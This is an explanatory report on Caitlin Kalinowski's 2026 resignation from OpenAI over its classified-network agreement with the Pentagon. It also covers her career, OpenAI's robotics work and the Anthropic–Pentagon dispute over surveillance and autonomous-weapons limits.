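# Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation from OpenAI over its Pentagon agreement

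## The resignation and what a reader needs to know first

On 7 March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations teams at the AI company OpenAI, announced that she had resigned. She resigned over an agreement OpenAI had reached eight days earlier to deploy its AI models on the classified networks of the Pentagon, the US defense department. *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026) reprints her post in full. In it, Kalinowski accepted that AI has a role in national security, but said that "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" had received too little deliberation. OpenAI confirmed her departure and defended the agreement.

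### The companies and the department

OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and can write, summarize or translate text, or produce computer code, in response to typed requests. Its answers read well but are sometimes wrong. OpenAI also works on robots and other hardware, which was Kalinowski's field.

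Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, makes the Claude models. Its founders in 2021 included Daniela Amodei, a former vice president at OpenAI, and her brother Dario. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that the Pentagon was for a time "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's. Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted written limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and on fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted the models for "all lawful purposes", a contract phrase that lets the government use a system for anything the law allows unless the contract says otherwise. When the talks failed, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a government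 label that restricts the use of a company's products in defense work.

Both companies were already willing to work for the military, so the quarrel was about terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close relations between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain.

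The Pentagon, the Department of Defense (DoD) and the Department of War (DoW) are all names for the same body, which runs the US armed forces. "The Pentagon" is an informal name taken from the department's headquarters building in Virginia, and "Department of Defense" is its legal name. In September 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order rebranding it the Department of War, though a full legal change requires an act of Congress, as Vincent (2026) noted in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The House of Representatives passed a defense bill containing the new name on 22 July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *House votes for Department of War renaming* (2026). The vote was 216 to 212. In late October the executive order was still the only basis for the new name, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department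 of War’ Name Into Law* (2026). OpenAI uses the newer name in its own documents, and much of the press keeps the older one.

### A language model on a classified network

When a member of the public uses ChatGPT, the request travels over the internet to a data center, where the model produces an answer that is sent back. A classified network is a government computer network for handling secret information, and it has no connection to the public internet. Its users therefore cannot reach the servers that the public uses. They need a copy of the model installed on computers inside the network, where their requests, their documents and the answers all stay.

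The model works much as it does elsewhere. The larger difference is that only people with a security clearance may enter the system, so most of OpenAI's staff cannot see what military users ask for or what they get back. To address this, OpenAI planned to place engineers and safety researchers with clearances alongside the government's users, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The infrastructure was also incomplete at the time of the announcement, because OpenAI's models were not yet available on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*.

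Most military uses of language models are desk work. Staff use them to summarize intelligence reports, compare versions of a plan, draft orders and policy papers, or search a large archive for one fact. An intelligence officer who starts a shift with sixty overnight reports about one port might ask a model for a one-page summary of what has changed and where the reports disagree. The officer would then check the summary against the originals, because a model's errors can be as fluent as the rest of its writing.

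One system that runs such models is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence so that commanders can follow a battlefield and pick targets. Vincent reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had moved all its Maven work off Anthropic's models months earlier. Michael told reporters that Maven's users had seen newer versions of ChatGPT and liked them "a lot better than Anthropic", and that they found xAI's model Grok faster than both. Michael was in charge of technology policy at the department making the switch, so his praise warrants some caution. His remarks indicate that ChatGPT is used in a system for military operations, not just for office paperwork, but they don't show which tasks the models perform inside Maven.

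Kalinowski objected to OpenAI's agreement on classified networks, not to its separate project for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon portal with 3 million military and civilian users. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the portal in February 2026, before the classified agreement (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). The portal's models are cleared for "Impact Level 5", the department's grade for sensitive but unclassified information. Vincent reported that staff use ChatGPT there for planning, policy, logistics and administrative tasks such as filling in travel forms. One official complained that GenAI.mil gave no way to build agents (programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task) or to connect the model to an email inbox, and that twenty minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems.

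### The terms of the dispute

Judicial oversight is review by a court, usually through a warrant or order, before or during surveillance. For example, an FBI agent who wants to read a suspect's email has to persuade a judge to sign a warrant. Surveillance without judicial oversight can still be legal, and the agency may still follow careful rules of its own.

Commercially acquired data is personal information that the government buys from companies. For example, an agency might pay a data broker for location records from phone apps and look up which phones were at a certain address overnight. The agency would generally need a warrant to demand the same history from a phone company, but US agencies have usually not sought one when they buy the records. This is why disputes over surveillance without judicial oversight soon involve purchased data, and why OpenAI and the Pentagon explicitly addressed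 it when they added language to their agreement on 2 March.

Lethal autonomy is the ability of a weapon system to select and attack people without a further human decision. For example, a drone has this ability if it can patrol an area, find a person who matches a stored description and fire without human approval. It does not if a pilot has to watch the video and press the trigger, no matter how much software helps to fly it. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09, and the agreement with OpenAI cites the January 2023 version.

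Human authorization is a person's approval of a use of lethal force, either for a single attack or for a class of attacks. An officer may approve one strike on one truck. A commander may also approve in advance, for the next hour, attacks on any boat of a certain type inside a marked zone, and leave the weapon to find the boats. In the second case, a human has authorized the force, but no human has chosen the particular people it kills. Someone who accepts approval of a class of attacks could accept that arrangement, but someone who insists on approval of each attack would reject it. Kalinowski did not specify in her resignation post which kind of approval she meant.

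A safety stack is the set of technical safeguards around a deployed model. It includes refusals, which a company trains into the model, and classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers for forbidden content. If a user asks for the home addresses of everyone who organized a protest, the model may refuse; if it starts to comply, a classifier may block the answer. OpenAI stated that it keeps full discretion over the safety stack in its Pentagon deployment. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that documents from a freedom-of-information lawsuit showed the military had wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates".

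Cloud deployment means running a model in a data center that users reach over a network, as when an analyst at a terminal sends it a question. Edge deployment means running the model on a device in the field, such as a drone that carries its own copy and can keep using it after an enemy jams the radio link. Much of OpenAI's case depends on this difference. The company argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model at the edge, and that an agreement limited to the cloud therefore keeps its technology out of them.

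### Too fast, or wrong

A person can object to how a decision was made or to what was decided. People often raise both objections at once, and the two are easy to confuse, but either can be right when the other is wrong. For example, a city council can approve a safe bridge without holding a hearing, or a dangerous one after ten years of hearings.

The complaint about process is that OpenAI agreed too fast, before it had settled and written down the limits on military use. Judging this complaint requires knowing when the negotiations took place, who inside the company saw the terms, and how complete those terms were on the day of the announcement. The complaint about content is that the agreement permits something it should forbid. Judging that requires reading the wording, looking up the laws and policies it refers to, and asking who could enforce it. A later correction can resolve the complaint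 about content without resolving the one about process. Even if the language added on 2 March closed every gap in the surveillance terms, OpenAI would still have announced the agreement before closing them.

The public statements of March 2026 addressed both process and content. Kalinowski called the matter "a governance concern first and foremost" and wrote that OpenAI had announced the agreement "without the guardrails defined", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). Those are complaints about process, although the two uses she named are matters of content. OpenAI's reply dealt with content. It restated the company's red lines, the uses it will not permit even if a customer wants them, as "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*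 (2026). Altman did acknowledge that the way the agreement was announced had looked "opportunistic", as Goldman reported.

### Main dates

- November 2024: Kalinowski joins OpenAI from Meta, where she had led the development of augmented reality glasses. She will work first on robotics, to "help bring AI into the physical world", in the words of her announcement in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hires Meta’s former Orion head to lead its robotics efforts*.
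- 9 February 2026: OpenAI announces a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work.
- 27 February 2026: OpenAI and the Pentagon reach their agreement on classified networks, and Altman announces it the same night. OpenAI publishes an explanation and some of the contract language the next day.
- 2 March 2026: OpenAI announces additional contract language on domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses commercially acquired data.
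- 7 March 2026: Kalinowski resigns.
- August 2026: Kalinowski joins Anthropic, according to 钟 (2026), in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168 that refers to reporting by The Information and Fortune.
- 31 August 2026: The Pentagon opens ChatGPT to users of GenAI.mil.
- 10 September 2026: Michael tells reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work has moved from Anthropic's models to those of other companies.
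- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court in Washington upholds the supply chain risk designation of Anthropic by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A district judge in California had ruled for the company in late August, in a separate case; the Pentagon had made the designation under two different laws. Anthropic says that it may ask the full appeals court to review the decision.

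## Kalinowski's career and OpenAI's robotics program before the resignation

Kalinowski is a mechanical engineer who had spent about twenty years designing computers and headsets when she joined OpenAI. She grew up in New Hampshire and studied product design at Stanford University. After three years she left to work for OQO, a San Francisco company that made pocket-sized computers, according to the encyclopedia entry *Caitlin Kalinowski*. She then moved to Apple, where she worked half-time while she went back to Stanford to finish her degree, which she received in 2007.

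### Laptops, headsets and glasses

Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) has the best dated record of Kalinowski's career. She sits on Axon's board, and companies listed in the US have to describe their directors' careers to shareholders. She worked at Apple as a product design engineer from October 2005 to January 2013. She was a technical lead on the Mac Pro and the MacBook Air, and belonged to the team behind the first "unibody" MacBook Pro, whose case Apple cut from a single block of aluminum.

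In February 2013 she joined Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021. According to Axon, she led Facebook's virtual reality hardware from then until March 2022, but that can't be quite right, because Facebook didn't buy the headset maker Oculus until 2014. *Caitlin Kalinowski* has a more detailed account: she first worked on Facebook's Bluetooth beacon, a small transmitter for shops, then became head of product design at Oculus after the purchase and acting head of hardware in 2018. Her products there included the Oculus Rift, a headset that plugs into a computer, and the Oculus Go, which works without one.

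From March 2022 to July 2024 she led the hardware team for Meta's augmented reality glasses. Augmented reality lays images over what the wearer sees instead of replacing it, as virtual reality does, so the screens, sensors and battery have to fit into glasses that the wearer can see through. Meta unveiled the team's prototype, Orion, in September 2024, after she had left.

### The Axon board seat

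Since 2019 Kalinowski has also been a director of Axon, an Arizona company that sells equipment and software to police forces. Its products include TASER stun devices, body cameras, drones, license plate readers and an online service for storing video evidence. Axon announced her appointment on 28 August 2019, while she was head of virtual reality hardware at Facebook (Rivers, 2019).

Both sides gave training as the reason. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, looked forward to her help with the company's virtual reality strategy, especially "empathy-based VR training" for police officers, according to the trade site Critical Comms. Kalinowski said she was excited by the chance "to use hardware, software and data to improve officer training".

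Kalinowski joined Axon's board five years before she started at OpenAI and remained on it after she left. In April 2026 she was a member of its audit committee and chaired its enterprise risk and compliance committee, whose responsibilities include cybersecurity. Shareholders re-elected her for another year on 28 May 2026. Of the votes cast for or against her, 98.5% were in favor, according to figures in Axon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

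### OpenAI's first robotics team

OpenAI had worked on robots years before it hired Kalinowski. Its best-known robotics project was Dactyl, a system for controlling a robot hand with humanlike fingers. In 2019, the hand solved a Rubik's Cube on its own. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI重新组建机器人团队 27个招聘岗位揭示全栈硬件战略* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, the researchers trained the system in a computer simulation, where practice is inexpensive and can't damage the hardware, and then transferred it to a real hand.

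The transfer is the hard part because no simulation matches the real world exactly, and a program that has adapted to the quirks of one simulator tends to fail on a physical machine. OpenAI used a technique called automatic domain randomization, in which the software kept changing the simulated conditions, such as the size of the cube or the friction of the fingers, and widened the range of changes as the program improved. A program that can handle thousands of slightly different simulated hands has a good chance of handling a real one, which is in effect one more variation.

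OpenAI closed the team anyway, almost certainly in 2020, though some sources say 2021. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) gives the earlier date, as does a January 2026 Business Insider article excerpted in Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's renewed push into robotics*. TMTPost's *OpenAI 曾说只做大脑，如今招了 27 个制造身体的员工* is among the sources that give 2021. According to Huxiu, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the robotics research, confirmed in 2021 that the team was gone, and writers who use the later year are probably dating the closure from that confirmation.

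Zaremba's main reason was a shortage of data. Language models learn from text that already exists in enormous quantities, but there is no comparable store of robot movements, so somebody has to produce each example by running a machine. Zaremba also thought that other research was a more efficient route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the humanlike AI that OpenAI had set out to build. The company put its effort into large language models instead and released ChatGPT in late 2022.

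### The return to robotics

OpenAI returned to robotics first as an investor and supplier. In 2023 its start-up fund led a $23.5 million investment round in 1X, a Norwegian maker of humanoid robots, according to TMTPost. In February 2024 it took part in a $675 million round for Figure, an American competitor, and agreed to develop AI models for Figure's robots. Fortune (2024) reported that the companies did not disclose the financial terms of the collaboration. Figure expected the models to help its robots "process and reason from language", so that workers could instruct them in ordinary words. Thirteen days after the signing, Figure showed a robot holding a conversation with the help of an OpenAI model.

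Figure ended the partnership after a year, in February 2025, and said it would develop its own AI. Its founder, Brett Adcock, argued that a robot maker could not outsource its AI, just as it could not outsource its hardware.

OpenAI was already rebuilding its robotics team when Kalinowski arrived in November 2024. Its plan to return to robotics had been public since that May, according to The Decoder, a German site that covers AI. In January 2025 the company began to advertise robotics jobs, including its first hardware roles. One early advertisement, *TPM Manager, Robotics*, was for a manager of technical programs who would help evaluate new combinations of sensors, computing parts and actuators, the motors that move a robot's joints. It listed the team's aims as general-purpose robots, which can take on many different tasks, and progress toward AGI in machines that act in the physical world.

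In February 2025 OpenAI opened a robotics laboratory in San Francisco, in the same building as its finance team. The lab was set up to address the shortage of training data that had ended the first program. Its staff produced data by teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot arm by hand while a computer records the camera images and the movement of each joint. With enough recordings, a model can learn to make similar movements by itself. According to TMTPost, the operators guided arms made by the company Franka using GELLO, a 3D-printed controller designed by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, that costs less than $300, and their tasks included putting a rubber duck in a cup, pushing bread into a toaster and folding clothes.

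Outsiders had to infer much about the program from its recruitment. In September 2025 Wired reported that job postings and new hires pointed to work on humanoid robots, according to a summary by The Decoder. The new hires included Chengshu Li, a Stanford researcher who had worked on tests for humanoid household robots. OpenAI had not confirmed that it planned to build a humanoid robot.

Business Insider published the first figures for the lab in January 2026, reporting that it employed about 100 data collectors and had more than quadrupled in size since it opened. Gizmochina added that at least a dozen robotics engineers worked there and that it ran around the clock. TMTPost reported in October 2026 that the lab had grown from 100 contractors to more than 400, but this looks like a misreading of the earlier reports, in which 100 is the number after the growth. OpenAI also planned a second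 lab in Richmond, across the bay.

By these numbers, the lab was a serious experiment but still a small part of the company. People familiar with the lab described its work as exploratory and not central to OpenAI's mission, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI Builds Humanoid Robotics Lab, Expands More Than Fourfold Since Launch* (2026). The lab was training robot arms, with a complete humanoid as a later goal. OpenAI was nevertheless preparing to manufacture in quantity. On 15 January 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked American manufacturers for proposals to supply parts such as chips and motors, without indicating how much it would spend or when.

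At the start of 2026, OpenAI's researchers thought the best approach to robot software was to build on models such as Sora, the company's video generator. A model that makes a realistic video of a falling cup must have learned something about how cups fall, and a robot needs similar knowledge to handle one. OpenAI abandoned that view within the year and disbanded the separate robotics team in November, as Shao reported.

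### What her job was

On 4 November 2024, Kalinowski announced on LinkedIn that she was joining OpenAI "to lead robotics and consumer hardware" and would focus on robotics first. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Meta Augmented Reality Vet Caitlin Kalinowski to Head Robotics Project* reported this as an appointment to run the robotics effort. Mobile World Live described her only as a member of a team that would develop robotics and consumer hardware. When she resigned, a Reuters headline called her the company's "Robotics head", and many other outlets used similar words.

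On 9 March 2026, two days after the resignation, OpenAI objected that Kalinowski "was not the head of all robotics at OpenAI". It said she was "responsible for hardware and operational topics within the Robotics Division", was not a researcher and did not lead robotics engineering. The Decoder printed the statement above its original article, *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). Aditya Ramesh led the division, and Peter Welinder headed a separate division for consumer hardware.

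OpenAI had an obvious interest in downplaying the departure, so its statement needs corroboration. The part about Ramesh has some. Altman later said that the robotics team had grown out of a research program on simulating the world, which Ramesh led, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. That also fits the researchers' early plan to build robotics on Sora. Altman is hardly independent either, but he was describing the team's origins, not Kalinowski.

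Kalinowski's LinkedIn post is good evidence of the job she understood she was taking in November 2024, but weaker evidence of the job she held sixteen months later, because OpenAI changed after she joined. In November 2024 it had not yet opened its robotics lab. In May 2025 it bought io Products, which the former Apple designer Jony Ive had co-founded, to lead the development of its hardware products. By March 2026, others were running whatever part of consumer hardware she had expected to run.

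Kalinowski's formal title at OpenAI doesn't show how many people she led, if any. Axon lists her as a former "Member of Technical Staff" who focused on AI and robotics. Fintool's *Caitlin Kalinowski*, a profile from when she still worked there, gives the same title, so Axon did not adopt it in response to the dispute. But AI companies give this title to engineers and researchers of very different seniority.

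The evidence best fits Kalinowski leading hardware and operations in March 2026, within a robotics division that Ramesh headed. "Head of robotics" overstates her position when she left, although her own announcement gave the press a reasonable basis for the title. The role OpenAI described was still substantial, because a lab with dozens of robot arms or operators on shifts depends on hardware and operations, but it is unclear which of the lab's staff reported to her. It is also unclear whether OpenAI narrowed her role after hiring her or never gave her the full role she had announced.

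Kalinowski's rank affects what readers can assume she knew, but not whether her criticism of the Pentagon agreement was correct. Neither version of her job put her in charge of language models or government contracts, so her position alone is not evidence that she had inside knowledge of the negotiations.

### Whether her team did military work

Nothing public ties Kalinowski's team to military work. The San Francisco lab's known tasks were household chores. Bloomberg's account of the request to suppliers mentions consumer devices, robotics and data centers, but no defense products. The early job advertisement describes a team interested in "a broad range of robotic form factors" and names no military customer. A later advertisement, OpenAI's *Robotics Software Engineer*, repeats most of that description and adds the aim "to improve peoples' lives". OpenAI also presented the Pentagon agreement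 as limited to cloud deployment, which would exclude running a model on a robot.

This evidence is limited because OpenAI kept the lab quiet for almost a year and job advertisements are unlikely to reveal sensitive projects. General-purpose robots could also have military uses that their designers never planned. For example, a robot that can carry boxes in a house could probably do the same in a barracks. Still, the public record gives no reason to think that Kalinowski resigned because the Pentagon wanted the robots her team was developing.

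## How OpenAI came to sign with the Pentagon, January 2024 to 27 February 2026

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited using its models for "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policies without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). The new version still prohibited harming people, for example by developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military.

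OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", and mentioned a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The DARPA plan explains the deletion better, since a company can hardly work with the agency under a ban on military use. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper on such risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the old policy was a clear prohibition, while the new one emphasized "flexibility and compliance with the law". Two years later, the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over whether compliance with the law was a sufficient limit.

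### The 2025 contract

In June 2025 OpenAI put its government work under one program, OpenAI for Government. Its existing partners included the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the national laboratories, among them Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. The program's first new partnership was a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) described the work as mostly administrative, such as improving how service members get health care and how officials review purchasing data, but it also included cyber defense. The company said every use had to comply with its usage policies.

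The Pentagon described the same contract more broadly, as covering prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise areas", according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. The contract was an "other transaction agreement", which lets the department buy prototypes outside the usual procurement rules. The $200 million was a ceiling, and the Pentagon committed less than $2 million at the start. A month later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office said that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI held awards with the same ceiling (CDAO, 2025).

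The $200 million contract from 2025 paid for prototypes, and OpenAI's models were still not running on classified systems in early March 2026, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026). The February agreement was a separate deal for classified networks and was worth much less. When asked on X about its value, OpenAI answered "a few million $", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*.

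OpenAI had chosen to stay out of classified work. "We have said no to previous deals in classified settings that Anthropic took," Altman wrote, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. OpenAI said it had declined because its safeguards and systems were not ready.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The best-dated record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from a lawsuit Anthropic filed in March. It relies largely on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, but the government left many undisputed.

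US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, the data company behind Maven. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models that could analyze Top Secret documents for national security customers. Anthropic dropped some of its civilian usage rules for these customers, but the remaining rules would have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The court found no sign that the department had objected to the usage rules during this time.

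The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's restrictions in the fall of 2025, when the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. It now wanted to use every version of Claude for "all lawful uses", with no further restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. OpenAI would therefore have faced the same demand whatever happened to Anthropic.

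Relations worsened over the military raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Metz, The Wall Street Journal reported on 15 February that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Hegseth and others took this as resistance to military use. Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. He did not identify any attempt to stop the operation or the use of Claude in it.

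### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon argued that military policy should be set by the president, who commands the armed forces and answers to voters. On this view, a software company, which answers to its owners, in effect makes military policy if its terms forbid something that the law allows. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael complained to the press that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing "Department of War things".

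The department also argued that the law already set the limits. After its own talks, OpenAI reported that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and did not plan to use OpenAI's models for it. On this view, Anthropic's exceptions either were redundant or would, as Michael put it in a memorandum, "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

Michael also objected on practical grounds, arguing that an officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a vendor to answer the phone. He said in a declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in operations and had offered contract language saying so. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restrictions beyond its usage policies.

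Anthropic accepted much of the argument about authority. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that existing law was not enough to prevent mass surveillance. Each record the government buys without a warrant may reveal little, but a capable model can combine many records into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for millions of people. Amodei thought such surveillance was legal only because the law had "not yet caught up" with AI.

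His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but said it had not accepted.

The surveillance dispute depends on what the law permits. If the law already bans everything Anthropic wanted to exclude, the Pentagon would lose nothing by repeating the ban in a contract. But if the law lets an agency build profiles of Americans from commercially acquired data, as Amodei's example shows is possible, "all lawful uses" lets the agency do that with Claude. The Pentagon's assurance therefore did not answer Anthropic's concern about surveillance.

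The argument from authority is weaker against a supplier that states in advance what it will not sell than against one that wants to approve operations as they happen, because the government can still buy elsewhere. Amodei conceded that it could, and his head of policy testified that he had offered Michael an orderly handover if the Pentagon preferred another supplier. Concern for democratic control was therefore a good reason to replace Anthropic, but not to punish it.

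### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon on Tuesday 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday to accept all lawful uses. He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk if it refused. He also raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei pointed out that the two threats were contradictory because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

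On Thursday Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company was not leaving the talks. Michael called Amodei a liar on social media that night.

Most of what is known about the final hours comes from anonymous sources. The New York Times spoke to a dozen people with knowledge of the negotiations for *How talks between anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, by Frenkel, Metz and Barnes. People on both sides said that by Friday the parties disagreed only over a few words about surveillance. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but it wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on unclassified commercial data about Americans. Michael wanted to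 collect and analyze such data, including locations and browsing histories.

thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a commentator's analysis based partly on private sources, gives a similar account. It adds a dispute over the words "as appropriate", which the Pentagon wanted to attach to its promise of human oversight and the ability to switch a system off. Anthropic's lawyers thought those words would let the department excuse itself from the promise. If these accounts are right, the Pentagon was prepared to negotiate exceptions to "all lawful uses" in private while rejecting them in public, and purchased data was the obstacle that remained.

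At 3:47 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, while the talks continued, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out. According to the Times' unnamed sources, Michael asked to speak to Amodei near the deadline, but Amodei was in a meeting with his executives and needed more time. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

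Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). It said that it would challenge any designation in court, and that Hegseth had no authority over contractors' dealings with Anthropic outside their Pentagon work. The formal letter arrived on 4 March, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

In his memorandum supporting the designation, Michael went beyond the dispute over terms, arguing that Anthropic could corrupt Claude through its updates and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Corrupted updates would be a real supply chain risk. But Anthropic testified that it could not access or alter a model once it was running on the government's classified systems, and Michael did not contest this when he had the chance.

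### OpenAI's three days

OpenAI negotiated its agreement between Hegseth's ultimatum and the night of the deadline. On Wednesday 25 February, Altman and Michael discussed a deal by phone, according to the Times' unnamed sources. "I needed to hurry and find alternatives," Michael later told The New Yorker, as quoted by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump."

The call may not have been their first conversation about classified work. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that talks on moving ChatGPT into classified systems had "accelerated" during the dispute, and Altman said they "shifted into high gear" that week. OpenAI's earlier talks with the Pentagon were about unclassified work, unlike Anthropic's.

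OpenAI and the Pentagon had a rough framework within a day of the call, according to Frenkel and colleagues. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's central term, use for all lawful purposes, and obtained the right to put its own technical safeguards on the models. The two sides probably moved so quickly largely because OpenAI accepted that term. Anthropic had spent months trying to write exceptions into the contract, whereas OpenAI relied on its safeguards, the law and its own staff to protect its red lines.

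On Thursday evening Altman told OpenAI's employees in a memo that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". He said OpenAI had long believed "AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons" and was negotiating for classified work under conditions that would preserve such limits. A person familiar with the talks said there was no agreement yet and the talks could still collapse, according to Newser's *OpenAI Chief Jumps Into Pentagon-Anthropic AI Fray*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. This doesn't rule out a rough framework, but it means Altman was publicly supporting Anthropic's red lines while privately negotiating a contract that could replace Anthropic's.

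On Friday morning Altman told CNBC that the Pentagon should not be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act. He said of Anthropic, "I mostly trust them as a company", according to OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). The same morning OpenAI announced a $50 billion deal that brought its technology to Amazon's cloud service, Hvylya reported, citing The New Yorker. OpenAI lacked the security accreditation for the classified systems that used Claude, and Amazon's service was already an important part of the Pentagon's infrastructure.

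OpenAI's staff heard about the emerging agreement at a company meeting on Friday afternoon, just after Trump's order. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, relied on an unnamed attendee and a summary of the meeting. Altman told employees that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack and would not force a model to do a task it refused. He said the government was also willing to name OpenAI's red lines in the contract. According to the attendee, leaders said foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for them, although they accepted that governments spy on their adversaries.

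At 10 p.m. Altman was on the phone with Michael settling the last details, according to the Times' sources, and he then announced the agreement on X. The meeting had given employees a few hours' notice of an agreement whose details were still changing. This is relevant to Kalinowski's complaint about deliberation, but the accounts do not show whether she attended the meeting or who else at OpenAI reviewed the terms.

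The reason the Pentagon accepted OpenAI and not Anthropic is less certain. Altman thought that Anthropic had wanted "specific prohibitions in the contract, rather than citing applicable laws", and perhaps more operational control. Unnamed sources told the Times that Michael simply preferred Altman to Amodei. At the staff meeting, an OpenAI official said that Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly through blog posts. These explanations can all be true, and personal feelings would help to explain why the Pentagon and Anthropic could not resolve a difference of a few words on a day when the Pentagon was still working out terms with OpenAI.

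### What OpenAI said it wanted

OpenAI said it signed because it believed the US military needed strong AI models as its adversaries adopted their own, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI companies. It said it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI laboratory and to try to resolve matters with Anthropic.

Altman also held a political view close to the Pentagon's. During his question session on X on Saturday 28 February, he said he was terrified of a world in which "AI companies act like they have more power than the government", according to Kahn (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. He said he would be equally terrified if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

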